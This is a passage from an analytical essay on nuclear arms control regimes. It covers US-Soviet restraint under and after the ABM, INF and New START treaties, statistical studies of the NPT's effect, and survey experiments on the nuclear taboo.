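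A single case can refute a strong claim, as the failure of the Baruch Plan refutes the claim that dominance guarantees a regime. Documents can also show how a decision came about, as the Gromyko record does for the bargaining of 1966. But one case cannot show how often power or learning produces regimes, or clearly separate the effects of causes that change together. Comparing 1968 with 1995 helps only a little, because by 1995 the members already had the treaty and 25 years of experience with it.

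The records are also uneven. Ogilvie-White warned in 1996 that scholars knew most about the states that were open about their nuclear weapons and tended to apply what they learned there to secretive ones. Later events can also change what a case shows, as with her discussion of Ukraine. In 1993 Mearsheimer had predicted that Ukraine would keep the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory because it feared Russia. Ukraine agreed to give them up the following year, and Ogilvie-White counted this against his theory, adding that Ukraine had faced no security threats since. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Mearsheimer was still wrong about what Ukraine would do, but he had better grounds for his concern about Russia than the evidence in 1996 suggested.

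## Historical case study: partial regimes between the United States and the Soviet Union

The superpowers gave up little under the NPT, which mainly restrains other states. Limits on their own weapons are a harder test for regime theory, because each government had to go without weapons it could afford while its most dangerous enemy kept thousands, and no stronger state could enforce the bargain. Grieco's problem of relative gains is also most severe between such enemies.

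### Nye's five areas

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) concluded that no overall regime governed US-Soviet security relations, but that regimes constrained the two sides in parts of the relationship. He regretted that scholars explained this relationship by power alone and applied the ideas of regimes and learning only to economics. He divided the nuclear relationship into five areas and found that the degree of learning varied among them. He also thought that learning produced rules and that rules produced further learning.

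Nye distinguished simple learning from complex learning. In simple learning, a government finds better means to the same end, as when an air force strengthens its missile silos because enemy missiles have become more accurate. In complex learning, the government sees that its aims conflict and changes its priorities. For example, it may decide not to defend its cities against missiles because the defences would prompt its enemy to build more missiles.

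The table summarises the history of the five areas up to 1987.

| Area | Learning | Joint rules |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Extensive on both sides | Very few, and those vague |
| Control problems (accidents, misunderstandings, unauthorised launches) | Considerable, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 | A hotline (1963) and agreements on nuclear accidents (1971) and naval incidents (1972) |
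| Proliferation | Extensive, with similar lessons on both sides | The NPT, safeguards and export guidelines |
| Arms race stability | Uneven and often late | Limits on missile defences and long-range missiles |
| Structure of deterrent forces | Little that the two sides shared | Hardly any |

Leaders on both sides learned early how destructive nuclear weapons were. Eisenhower said of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The argument over nuclear war lasted longer in Moscow. Nye quotes a Soviet general who wrote in 1965 that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea of thermonuclear war as an instrument of politics. A lieutenant colonel objected that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament". The superpowers became much more cautious, but they wrote almost none of it into rules.

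The United States and the Soviet Union made more rules about controlling the risk of accidental war. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a hotline within a year. The 1972 naval agreement dealt with a more routine danger. Ships and aircraft of the two navies had been harassing one another at sea, and sometimes collided. The agreement banned practices such as simulated attacks and provided for yearly meetings between the navies. Such rules are fairly easy to keep because neither side wants an accidental war.

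The superpowers cooperated to limit proliferation even when their relations were poor, though this mostly meant restraining other countries rather than themselves. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test site, and both then pressed South Africa to stop.

Arms race stability concerns how one side's weapons lead the other to build more. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets, although senators had called for a halt to testing them. The Soviet Union copied the technology, and its larger missiles could carry enough warheads to threaten American silos. Kissinger later regretted not having thought harder about the consequences, but he learned this lesson only after both countries had built the weapons.

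The two sides agreed least about which forces deter best. The Soviet Union relied on large land-based missiles, while the United States put more of its warheads on submarines. But Nye gives a small example of one side learning from the other. After seeing the Soviets keep rail-mobile missiles at their bases, the US Air Force decided that doing the same might be safe enough.

Leaders learned a great deal about destructive power but made few rules about it, so learning was not enough to produce a regime. Looking for regimes in parts of a relationship also has a problem, because a scholar who divides the relationship finely enough will probably find some part with rules. However, the parts of this relationship were somewhat independent. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a new missile treaty, but the two navies kept their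 agreement.

### How the idea of arms control reached Moscow

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the rules on missile defence to a group of American experts. He called them an epistemic community, a network of people with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes and values and pursue a common policy. The group included economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and scientists who advised the president.

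At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles before they were launched. Thomas Schelling generalized from this kind of problem, arguing that two enemies are both safer if neither can gain by striking first, so they share an interest in limiting weapons that reward a first strike. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, helped direct a 1957 government study of defence, which convinced him that no defensive effort could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war if the Soviets kept trying to match it.

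On this reasoning, defending cities could be dangerous. A country with good missile defences might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The enemy would then build more missiles, or feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. Many American officers found such theories odd. According to Adler, even the arms controllers were several factions, held together partly by their opposition to rival groups.

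The US government adopted the experts' ideas as some of the experts gained influence. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later argued against large missile defences. The ideas also reached Soviet scientists through private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, but Soviet officials were harder to persuade. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara told Premier Alexei Kosygin that Soviet defences would only make the United States build more missiles. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and offence was not. Yet in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defences and allowed each side two small sites.

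The order of events supports Adler's claim that the experts influenced the treaty. They had published their main arguments by 1961, more than a decade before the treaty. Their conclusion was counterintuitive, and Soviet leaders rejected it before they accepted a treaty that embodied it. The years of argument would be harder to explain if both governments had simply seen an obvious shared interest.

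But the Soviets had other reasons to sign. By 1970 they had stopped building their missile defense system around Moscow at 64 launchers, well short of what American intelligence had expected. The United States had begun its own system, and the Soviet Union had good reason to fear losing a technological race. To show that the experts' ideas made the difference, a historian would need records of Soviet leaders using those ideas in private to decide policy, not just their acceptance of the treaty.

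Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, also doubts that the search for a stable nuclear balance explains Cold War arms control. He argues that the superpowers used negotiations to prevent war and to contain challenges to their joint dominance. His argument reduces how much the experts' ideas can explain, but it is compatible with Adler's account, because experts may have designed a treaty that leaders wanted for other reasons.

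### Self-interest and deterrence

Jervis doubted that any of this amounted to a regime. His 1985 article *From Balance to Concert* argued that the Concert of Europe had an independent influence on states' conduct, but that US-Soviet restraint followed immediate self-interest so closely that the idea of a regime added nothing to the explanation. He thought this was true even during the détente of the 1970s. That period of relaxed tension produced the 1972 agreements, so it should have been one of the best cases for a regime.

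Weber (1990), in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons*, disagreed with this judgement but explained why cooperation began without relying on Nye's account of learning or Adler's account of experts. He argued that nuclear weapons transformed international politics in the 1960s, not when they were invented, because it was then that both sides deployed so many that either could devastate the other even after being attacked. This gave the superpowers a role no other state had, which Weber called "joint custodianship" of the international system.

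The timing gives Weber's argument some support. The Cuban missile crisis may explain the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the much broader détente of the early 1970s followed several fairly calm years. By then, both sides had large forces that could survive an attack. Weber accepts that the Concert involved closer cooperation in some areas, such as joint action against revolutions, but he replies to Jervis that détente went further in arms control and seemed to go beyond short-term self-interest.

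The agreements of 1972 give him mixed support. Soviet leaders treated a joint statement of principles on US-Soviet relations as the greatest achievement of détente, because they thought it recognized their country as a political equal. American leaders thought it much less important than the missile agreements. The two governments' expectations had not converged very far by 1973, when war broke out in the Middle East. Kissinger worked to reduce Soviet influence there, and Moscow complained that this violated the understandings of détente.

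Weber argues that détente collapsed, although both countries remained just as vulnerable, because their leaders adjusted to the new situation in different ways and at different speeds. This explanation is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, since slow adjustment could explain almost any failure to cooperate. He did make one clear prediction, that cooperation would go further in the 1990s than in the 1970s. In 1991 the two presidents signed START I, which required deep cuts in long-range weapons. But the Soviet Union dissolved five months later, so deterrence was not the only cause of the cooperation that followed.

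### Limits without treaties

Jervis, Nye and Weber wrote while most of the agreements were still in force. A treaty's end is a better test of whether a restraint depends on more than immediate interest, because governments no longer have a legal duty to maintain the restraint.

The Cold War had already provided one such test. The 1972 limits on long-range missile launchers expired in 1977, and both governments said they would keep observing them. They signed a replacement, SALT II, in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Both still stayed broadly within its main limits until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of them, citing Soviet violations. For nine years, the superpowers largely kept to limits that no treaty in force required. This restraint may have been self-interested, since neither could be sure of gaining from an unrestricted arms race, but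 it lasted through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's military build-up.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, arguing that it needed defences against smaller hostile states. The treaty ended the following June, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The United States began installing interceptors in 2004 and later had 44, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site. But these interceptors are meant to protect the whole country, which the treaty prohibited. In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a much larger system, including interceptors in space.

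The United States had spread the argument against missile defence but later rejected it, while Moscow continued to use it. This reversal is a problem for Adler's theory. Learning can be lost when new leaders bring different beliefs to office. The reversal is less of a problem for Weber's theory, since the American system was far too small to stop a full Russian attack.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and about two weeks later tested a type of missile the treaty had banned. Russia offered not to deploy such missiles where the United States had none, but in August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by this offer.

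### New START after its expiry

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Isachenkov 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits.

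Russia appears to have largely kept that promise. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the US government thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but was highly confident that it had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. The numerical restraint therefore continued for several years after inspections stopped, although it became harder to be confident in the numbers.

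In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American answer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Washington said it wanted a new agreement covering all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks while its arsenal was much smaller. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He added that he had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to do so.

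Lewis (2026) reports in *The 700 Club* that the United States and Russia were both still below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers as of late November. The last figures they exchanged, from September 2022, were 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia. Lewis proposes that they and China each promise to stay at or below 700. He thinks this would not require inspections, because satellites can count missiles and bombers well enough.

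Warheads are much harder to count because satellite images cannot show how many are inside a missile. In the same 2022 exchange, the United States reported 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549, one below the limit. Neither has shared comparable figures since the expiry, so no public count shows whether both are still within the limit. Lewis describes additional American warheads as a likely future response to China's build-up, not one already under way.

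American submarines offer a more visible sign. To comply with New START, the United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) reports that each submarine still had 20 working tubes in October 2026. But Congress had set aside money in 2025 to convert tubes back after the treaty expired, and the work takes time. Howard, a US Navy officer, argues that the country needs more tubes to deter Russia and China together.

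Nine months is a short test of restraint. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both countries had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits, and neither could replace those plans quickly. Adding warheads to existing missiles would be faster, so continued restraint there would be more significant, but no one can confirm it.

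### Testing and talks

Restraint on nuclear tests has lasted longer, although no global treaty banning all tests has ever been in force. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The United States and Russia signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but the United States never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Older treaties still ban tests in the atmosphere and limit the size of underground ones.

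In October 2025 Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and that his administration's later statements did not settle this. By the autumn of 2026, according to *В США провели испытание по обнаружению ядерных взрывов* (Aleshin, 2026), Russia was calling American preparations for nuclear tests a direct threat to the moratorium and promising to respond if the United States carried one out. *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (Moscow 24, 2026) reported that the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said on 15 November that testing might resume somewhere in the world.

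The United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada that autumn, using conventional explosives. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the purpose was to improve the detection of nuclear tests muffled by setting them off in a large underground space, a method that China is alleged to be using. The explosion was at least compatible with the moratorium. Neither Washington nor Moscow had announced a nuclear explosion by then.

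Talks on a replacement for New START have made little progress. In September the Kremlin said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms reduction talks (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the sentence about nuclear war to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The principle has therefore lasted longer than the ABM, INF and New START treaties, but governments can repeat it while giving up almost nothing.

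### Which restraints outlived their treaties

The table compares the main restraints in late 2026.

| Restraint | Legal position | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| No nationwide missile defence | Treaty ended in 2002 | The United States built a small system and plans a larger one |
| No intermediate-range ground-launched missiles | Treaty ended in 2019 | Both countries resumed work on such missiles |
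| No more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Treaty expired in 2026 | Both remain below the limit |
| No more than 1,550 deployed warheads | Treaty expired in 2026 | Russia makes a conditional promise; current numbers are uncertain |
| No nuclear test explosions | Comprehensive ban never entered into force | No announced tests since the early 1990s |

Jervis's view fits the first two cases best. The United States gave up the ABM Treaty when its leaders saw more benefit in defences, and the ban on intermediate-range missiles broke down once each side believed it had more to lose by keeping it. The long observance of SALT limits and the pause in testing are better evidence for Nye's view. Still, the United States may give up very little by not testing, because it can maintain its warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and it benefits from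 other countries not testing.

The limit on missiles and bombers is closer to a real test, because China's build-up has given American officials a reason to want larger forces. Lavrov's statement shows that at least one government expects the other to keep to the old limits without a treaty. But he described Russia's restraint as conditional on American numbers, so the restraint could be simple reciprocity between two cautious rivals. If the United States decided it needed more than 700 missiles and bombers and still held back because of the old limit, that would be much stronger evidence of a regime.

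## Statistics and surveys: do the rules change conduct and attitudes?

Statistical studies compare many states over many years to test whether those that join a treaty generally behave differently from those that don't. Case studies can't show this, though they can show how one government reached a decision. The simplest comparison favours the NPT, since nearly every state belongs to it and no more than six members were seeking nuclear weapons at any one time. But this comparison is very hard to interpret because governments choose whether to join.

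### How an ineffective treaty can look effective

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 want nuclear weapons and 80 do not. Half of the 20 start a weapons programme, and none of the 80 do. A treaty against nuclear weapons then opens for signature but does not change any state's conduct. Most of the 80 join, because membership requires them to give up almost nothing, while most of the 20 stay out.

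| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States that do not want weapons | 76 | 4 |
| States that want weapons | 4 | 16 |
| All states | 80 | 20 |
| States that start a programme | 2 | 8 |
| Share that start a programme | 2.5% | 40% |

Non-members are 16 times as likely as members to start a programme, even though the treaty has no effect. Comparing only the states that want weapons removes the error. Among those states, two of the four members and eight of the sixteen non-members start a programme, which is half of each group. If the treaty worked, the share would be lower among members.

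In practice, researchers can't sort states this way, because states that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out this problem and describes two kinds of member that the NPT might actually restrain. Some governments that planned to build weapons may have joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian technology, and then found that inspections hindered them. Others may have inherited membership from an earlier government and regretted it, but feared that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. If pressure brought in mostly states that wanted weapons, a simple comparison of members and non-members could make the treaty look less effective than it is.

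Researchers cannot rerun history without the NPT, or assign membership by lottery so that members and non-members differ only by chance. Instead, they have to compare members with non-members that closely resemble them.

### What the studies of the NPT found

In a count cited by CSIS, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found less proliferation among treaty members in six of 13 quantitative studies. The other seven had mixed results or showed no significant relationship.

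In one of the best-known studies, published in 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used data on states from the Second World War to 1992 to examine whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme and whether it had the weapons. They accounted for selection arising from the fact that only states with a programme can build weapons, but not for selection arising from states' choice to join the treaty. They found that members were less likely to start programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation in the international system as a whole.

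An ineffective treaty would produce these results. In the invented example, members rarely start programmes, yet the total is ten with or without the treaty. But a treaty with a modest effect could also produce them if something else was pushing the total up, which is quite possible because nuclear technology was spreading quickly during much of this period.

Fuhrmann and Lupu addressed selection more directly in 2016. Using data on each country in each year, they estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Membership was associated with a reduction of about 5.5 percentage points, or more than four-fifths.

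Matching works only for characteristics that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's secret wish for a bomb. A simple calculation shows how common that wish would have to be in each group to explain the results on its own. Suppose that the treaty has no effect, that governments with the wish pursue weapons in 20% of years, and that other governments never do. To produce the two estimates, about 33% of the matched non-members would need to have the wish, compared with about 6% of the matched members. The matching would have had to fail badly to leave such a wide gap. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks similarly suggested that a hidden factor would need to be quite large to reverse the result, though a smaller one could still have exaggerated the treaty's effect.

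The data are also weak because few states have ever had a weapons programme, and governments keep these programmes secret, so historians disagree about when some began and ended. Recoding a handful of cases can change a study's conclusions. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that the available data cannot settle the question.

Regime theory also predicts, more specifically, that members should comply more readily when they expect others to. Kaplow (2014) developed this idea into a theory in which members use a treaty's track record to judge how well it will work in future. The record should matter most where reciprocity is high, meaning that each state's gain from complying depends heavily on what the others do. Nuclear weapons are a good test case because a state's restraint is much more dangerous if its neighbour cheats. Kaplow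 later wrote a book on why the nuclear regime has been so successful, drawing on declassified documents and new data on membership and weapons programmes.

This approach comes closer than a count of members and non-members to testing whether shared expectations matter, but researchers still have to rule out common causes. If American pressure on several states increased at once, compliance would improve in all of them, and each could appear to be responding to the others' good behaviour.

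### American sanctions as a rival explanation

American pressure is also the main alternative to the treaty as an explanation for restraint. Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions have prevented many nuclear weapons programmes, although they seem to have a poor record. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Leaders who depended on American trade or protection then had a strong reason not to start a programme. Only fairly isolated governments went ahead, and they had the least to lose from sanctions.

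Suppose 20 governments are considering a nuclear weapons programme. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea for fear of US sanctions. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will count one success in five, but the threat and the sanctions together stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested whether dependence on the United States deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes once the threat of sanctions was credible. He found support for this idea using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He reports that nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards.

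The timing of the decline makes it hard to credit the NPT alone, since the treaty entered into force in 1970 and several states began programmes during that decade. Taiwan ratified it that year and still worked towards a weapon until the United States intervened. However, the decline also came soon after the main exporters tightened their rules. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald makes this point and concludes that the effects of American policy are hard to separate from those of other changes at the time. Andrew Coe accepts that the sanctions worked but thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part in the superpowers' collusion.

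The effects of sanctions and the regime are also hard to separate in principle. Miller himself suggests that states that depend on the United States may be more receptive to the norms it promotes. If so, dependence could restrain a government through persuasion as well as fear. The rules may also make sanctions easier to use, because critics can point to a clear breach if a state has promised not to build weapons and accepted inspections. A supporter of the regime could therefore accept most of Miller's evidence and argue that the rules took effect through American power.

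But if restraint depends mostly on American pressure, it should weaken as other states become less vulnerable to that pressure. Miller (2019) already suggested ways to keep sanctions useful, including quicker and more meaningful relief for states that agree to a deal.

### Does the NPT ask much of its members?

A treaty may have changed very little even if nearly every member complies with it. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. They attributed most failures to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changes that states cannot control, and argued that consultation and technical help work better than sanctions.

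Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the explanation. They compared treaties to the music that school orchestras choose. If a school district cuts rehearsals by 75% and its orchestra still makes no more mistakes than one in a neighbouring district, the reason may be that it switched from Mahler to Haydn, not that rehearsals are useless. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

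Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Deeper cuts benefit both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. If governments give the next period 95% of the weight of the present one, the threat of abandoning the agreement for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of abandoning it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A record of perfect compliance with small cuts is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with large ones.

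The NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons requires little of most members, because they had neither a weapons programme nor a realistic way to start one. It requires a great deal of a state with advanced industry, a hostile neighbour and no reliable ally. Few treaties place such unequal demands on their members, so an overall compliance rate is a particularly poor measure of the treaty's effect.

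The known violations fit the argument fairly well. They come mostly from governments with strong reasons to want the bomb, such as Iraq's and Libya's. These governments built secret facilities, which are hard to explain by vague wording or a lack of skill. Routine lapses in nuclear accounting fit the Chayeses' view better, and inspectors can often resolve them through correspondence and training. Enforcement has also mattered most where the treaty required most, although much of it came from the superpowers rather than the treaty.

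Article VI also supports Downs and colleagues' argument. Because it sets no target or deadline for disarmament, the nuclear-weapon states can claim to comply while keeping thousands of warheads. A treaty that required them to eliminate half of their warheads in ten years would have been much deeper, but they probably would not have signed it.

The depth of a commitment also changes over time, which makes it hard to measure. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what states would otherwise have done from their position when they signed or from the trend before that. By the first method, the NPT required almost nothing of a country that had no nuclear programme in 1970. But the commitment became permanent in 1995, and it binds later governments that may be richer, more skilled and more frightened than the one that signed, so it can deepen without any change in its wording. Almost all such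 countries have stayed in the treaty, which is better evidence for the regime than their original decision to join.

### The case for a nuclear taboo

Selection is less of a problem in studying the non-use of nuclear weapons, because nuclear-armed states have no general non-use treaty to join or avoid. But nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945, so the outcome does not vary, and historians have to look for the reasons for non-use.

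Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist most closely associated with the nuclear taboo, defines it as a belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, and distinguishes this belief from the record of non-use. This distinction avoids the circular reasoning that Keohane warned about, because she needs evidence of the belief apart from the conduct it is supposed to explain. She compared American decisions in the war against Japan in 1945 and in the Korean, Vietnam and Persian Gulf wars. In 1945, American leaders largely treated the atomic bomb as a legitimate weapon. She argues that a taboo developed over the following decades, first as an outside pressure on leaders and later as something many of them believed.

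Some of her best evidence comes from men who disliked the taboo. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on using atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They said this in private, so they weren't trying to appear moral. They evidently thought a widespread feeling against the weapons limited what they could do.

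The minutes are weaker evidence that the two men felt any obligation themselves. They may have seen the taboo as a political problem, like the loss of an ally. American commanders also had few good targets for atomic bombs in Korea and wanted to save their limited stock for a possible war in Europe.

The Vietnam War shows why motives are hard to infer from documents. In 1967, four scientists advising the Pentagon wrote a study of whether tactical nuclear weapons would help there. They concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive military advantage and might lead the other side to use such weapons against American bases. Their argument was entirely practical, but one of the four, the physicist Steven Weinberg, later admitted that for him, at least, no other conclusion had been possible. People with moral objections may give military reasons because they expect generals to find such reasons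 more persuasive.

For the Gulf War of 1991, Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He wrote in his memoirs that it would take many small nuclear weapons to damage a single division spread across the desert. The results unnerved him so much, he wrote, that he had the study destroyed. His account could be evidence of revulsion at nuclear weapons, of their military impracticality, or of both.

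The main alternative to a taboo is a tradition of non-use based on prudence, in which leaders hold back because using nuclear weapons would set a precedent that other states might follow, or would damage their country's reputation. A taboo should hold even when nuclear weapons offer a clear military advantage, whereas prudence may give way if the advantage is large enough. Survey researchers could test this difference.

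### What Americans say they would accept

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different versions of the same story. This removes the selection effect that complicates studies of the NPT.

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) gave Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was running a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and the United States could destroy it with nuclear or conventional weapons. Both attacks would kill about the same number of civilians. The study varied the chance that a conventional attack would succeed.

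| Chance that the nuclear strike succeeds | Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Respondents who prefer the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 19% |
| 90% | 70% | About 39% |
| 90% | 45% | About 51% |

Most people avoided the nuclear option when it offered no military advantage, so they had some aversion to it. But the aversion weakened steadily as the advantage grew, which a taboo should prevent. Those who opposed the strike seemed to worry mainly that it would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is much closer to prudence than to a taboo.

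Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested a scenario with higher stakes in a study published in 2017. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and the United States invades, but the war reaches a stalemate. The president can continue the ground war, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to end it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Sixty percent of respondents supported a bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, according to a Harvard newspaper's report of a talk by Sagan (Zhang 2017). Nearly 60% still supported it when the death toll was two million, according to *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* by Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog.

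Support for the nuclear attack was a little lower when respondents had to say which course they preferred. About 56% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians to the ground war, and about 48% preferred one that would kill two million. About 67% preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000. Using a nuclear weapon instead of conventional bombs therefore reduced support by roughly 11 points, much less than one would expect for something people regard as unthinkable.

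American support for the atomic bombing of Japan has fallen since 1945. According to War on the Rocks, 53.5% of Americans that year supported dropping both bombs, and another 22.7% wished the United States had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. By 2015 these figures had fallen to 28.5% and 2.9%, while the share opposed to using any bomb had risen from 4.5% to 14.4%. But someone who regrets the bombing of Hiroshima may still support a similar attack if it would save American soldiers in a current war.

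Invented stories may also produce misleading answers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object in *The Trump Taboo Test* that such stories lack real political stakes and context, so before the 2016 presidential election they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Most survey respondents read one account and answer within minutes, whereas in a real crisis people would hear opposition politicians, allies and retired officers argue against the president.

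In a study published in 2025, Sagan and Valentino tested arguments for and against nuclear use directly against each other. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Sagan's research centre at Stanford, reports that counterarguments largely cancelled the effects of most messages. One exception was the warning that American use would set a precedent and make attacks by other states more likely, which still reduced support for nuclear use. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects.

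This result counts against a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, but not against regime theory. A person who accepts the argument about precedent wants the United States to give up an advantage now because others may show the same restraint later, which is close to how Krasner described reciprocity.

### Other countries and other respondents

Most of these experiments took place in the United States, so the results might be specific to Americans. A 2022 comparison of the American, British, French and Israeli publics by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found considerable support outside the United States, too, for nuclear strikes in some circumstances. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco reported more aversion among Russians, whom they asked about a conflict with NATO. The studies used different scenarios, so one can't simply rank the countries by their results.

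In the widest survey so far, published in 2026, Sukin and colleagues questioned 27,250 people in 24 countries, including autocracies and several places where researchers had rarely asked about nuclear weapons. They found that people commonly support both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament. There were earlier signs of this in the United States, where most participants in the Iran experiment accepted a nuclear attack, but 65% of those in another study wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the 2017 prohibition treaty.

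Someone can want a world without nuclear weapons and still want their country to use them if the alternative is losing a war. This is a problem for researchers who treat support for disarmament as a sign of a taboo, because support for a ban in peacetime doesn't show what people would accept under attack.

Officials may be more cautious than the public. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan 2025) reports parallel experiments with members of the American public, before and after the start of the war in Ukraine, and with American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or considered the subject more important, gave answers closer to those of the officers and strategists.

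Reid Pauly reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from records of Cold War games in which American officials played out imaginary crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, more so than the public in recent polls. A game is somewhat closer to a real decision than a survey is, because it lasts longer and includes an opponent who responds, but the players still knew that nobody would die.

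Experts may be more cautious because of prudence or because they hold a moral norm. Logan's finding about knowledge fits both explanations equally well, since people who understand fallout, retaliation and the limits of nuclear targeting have more practical reasons to object. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to give officials a case where those practical objections were weak and see whether they still refused.

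### What surveys can and cannot show about leaders

Citizens don't vote on whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and in the United States the president alone can order a launch. Public opinion surveys therefore bear on non-use only indirectly, through what leaders think voters will tolerate. Sukin and colleagues cite several studies in which political and military leaders responded to public opinion about the use of force, including nuclear strikes. If most voters would accept a nuclear attack, a leader who wants to launch one has less to fear from them. The survey findings suggest that this possible constraint is weaker than many scholars had assumed.

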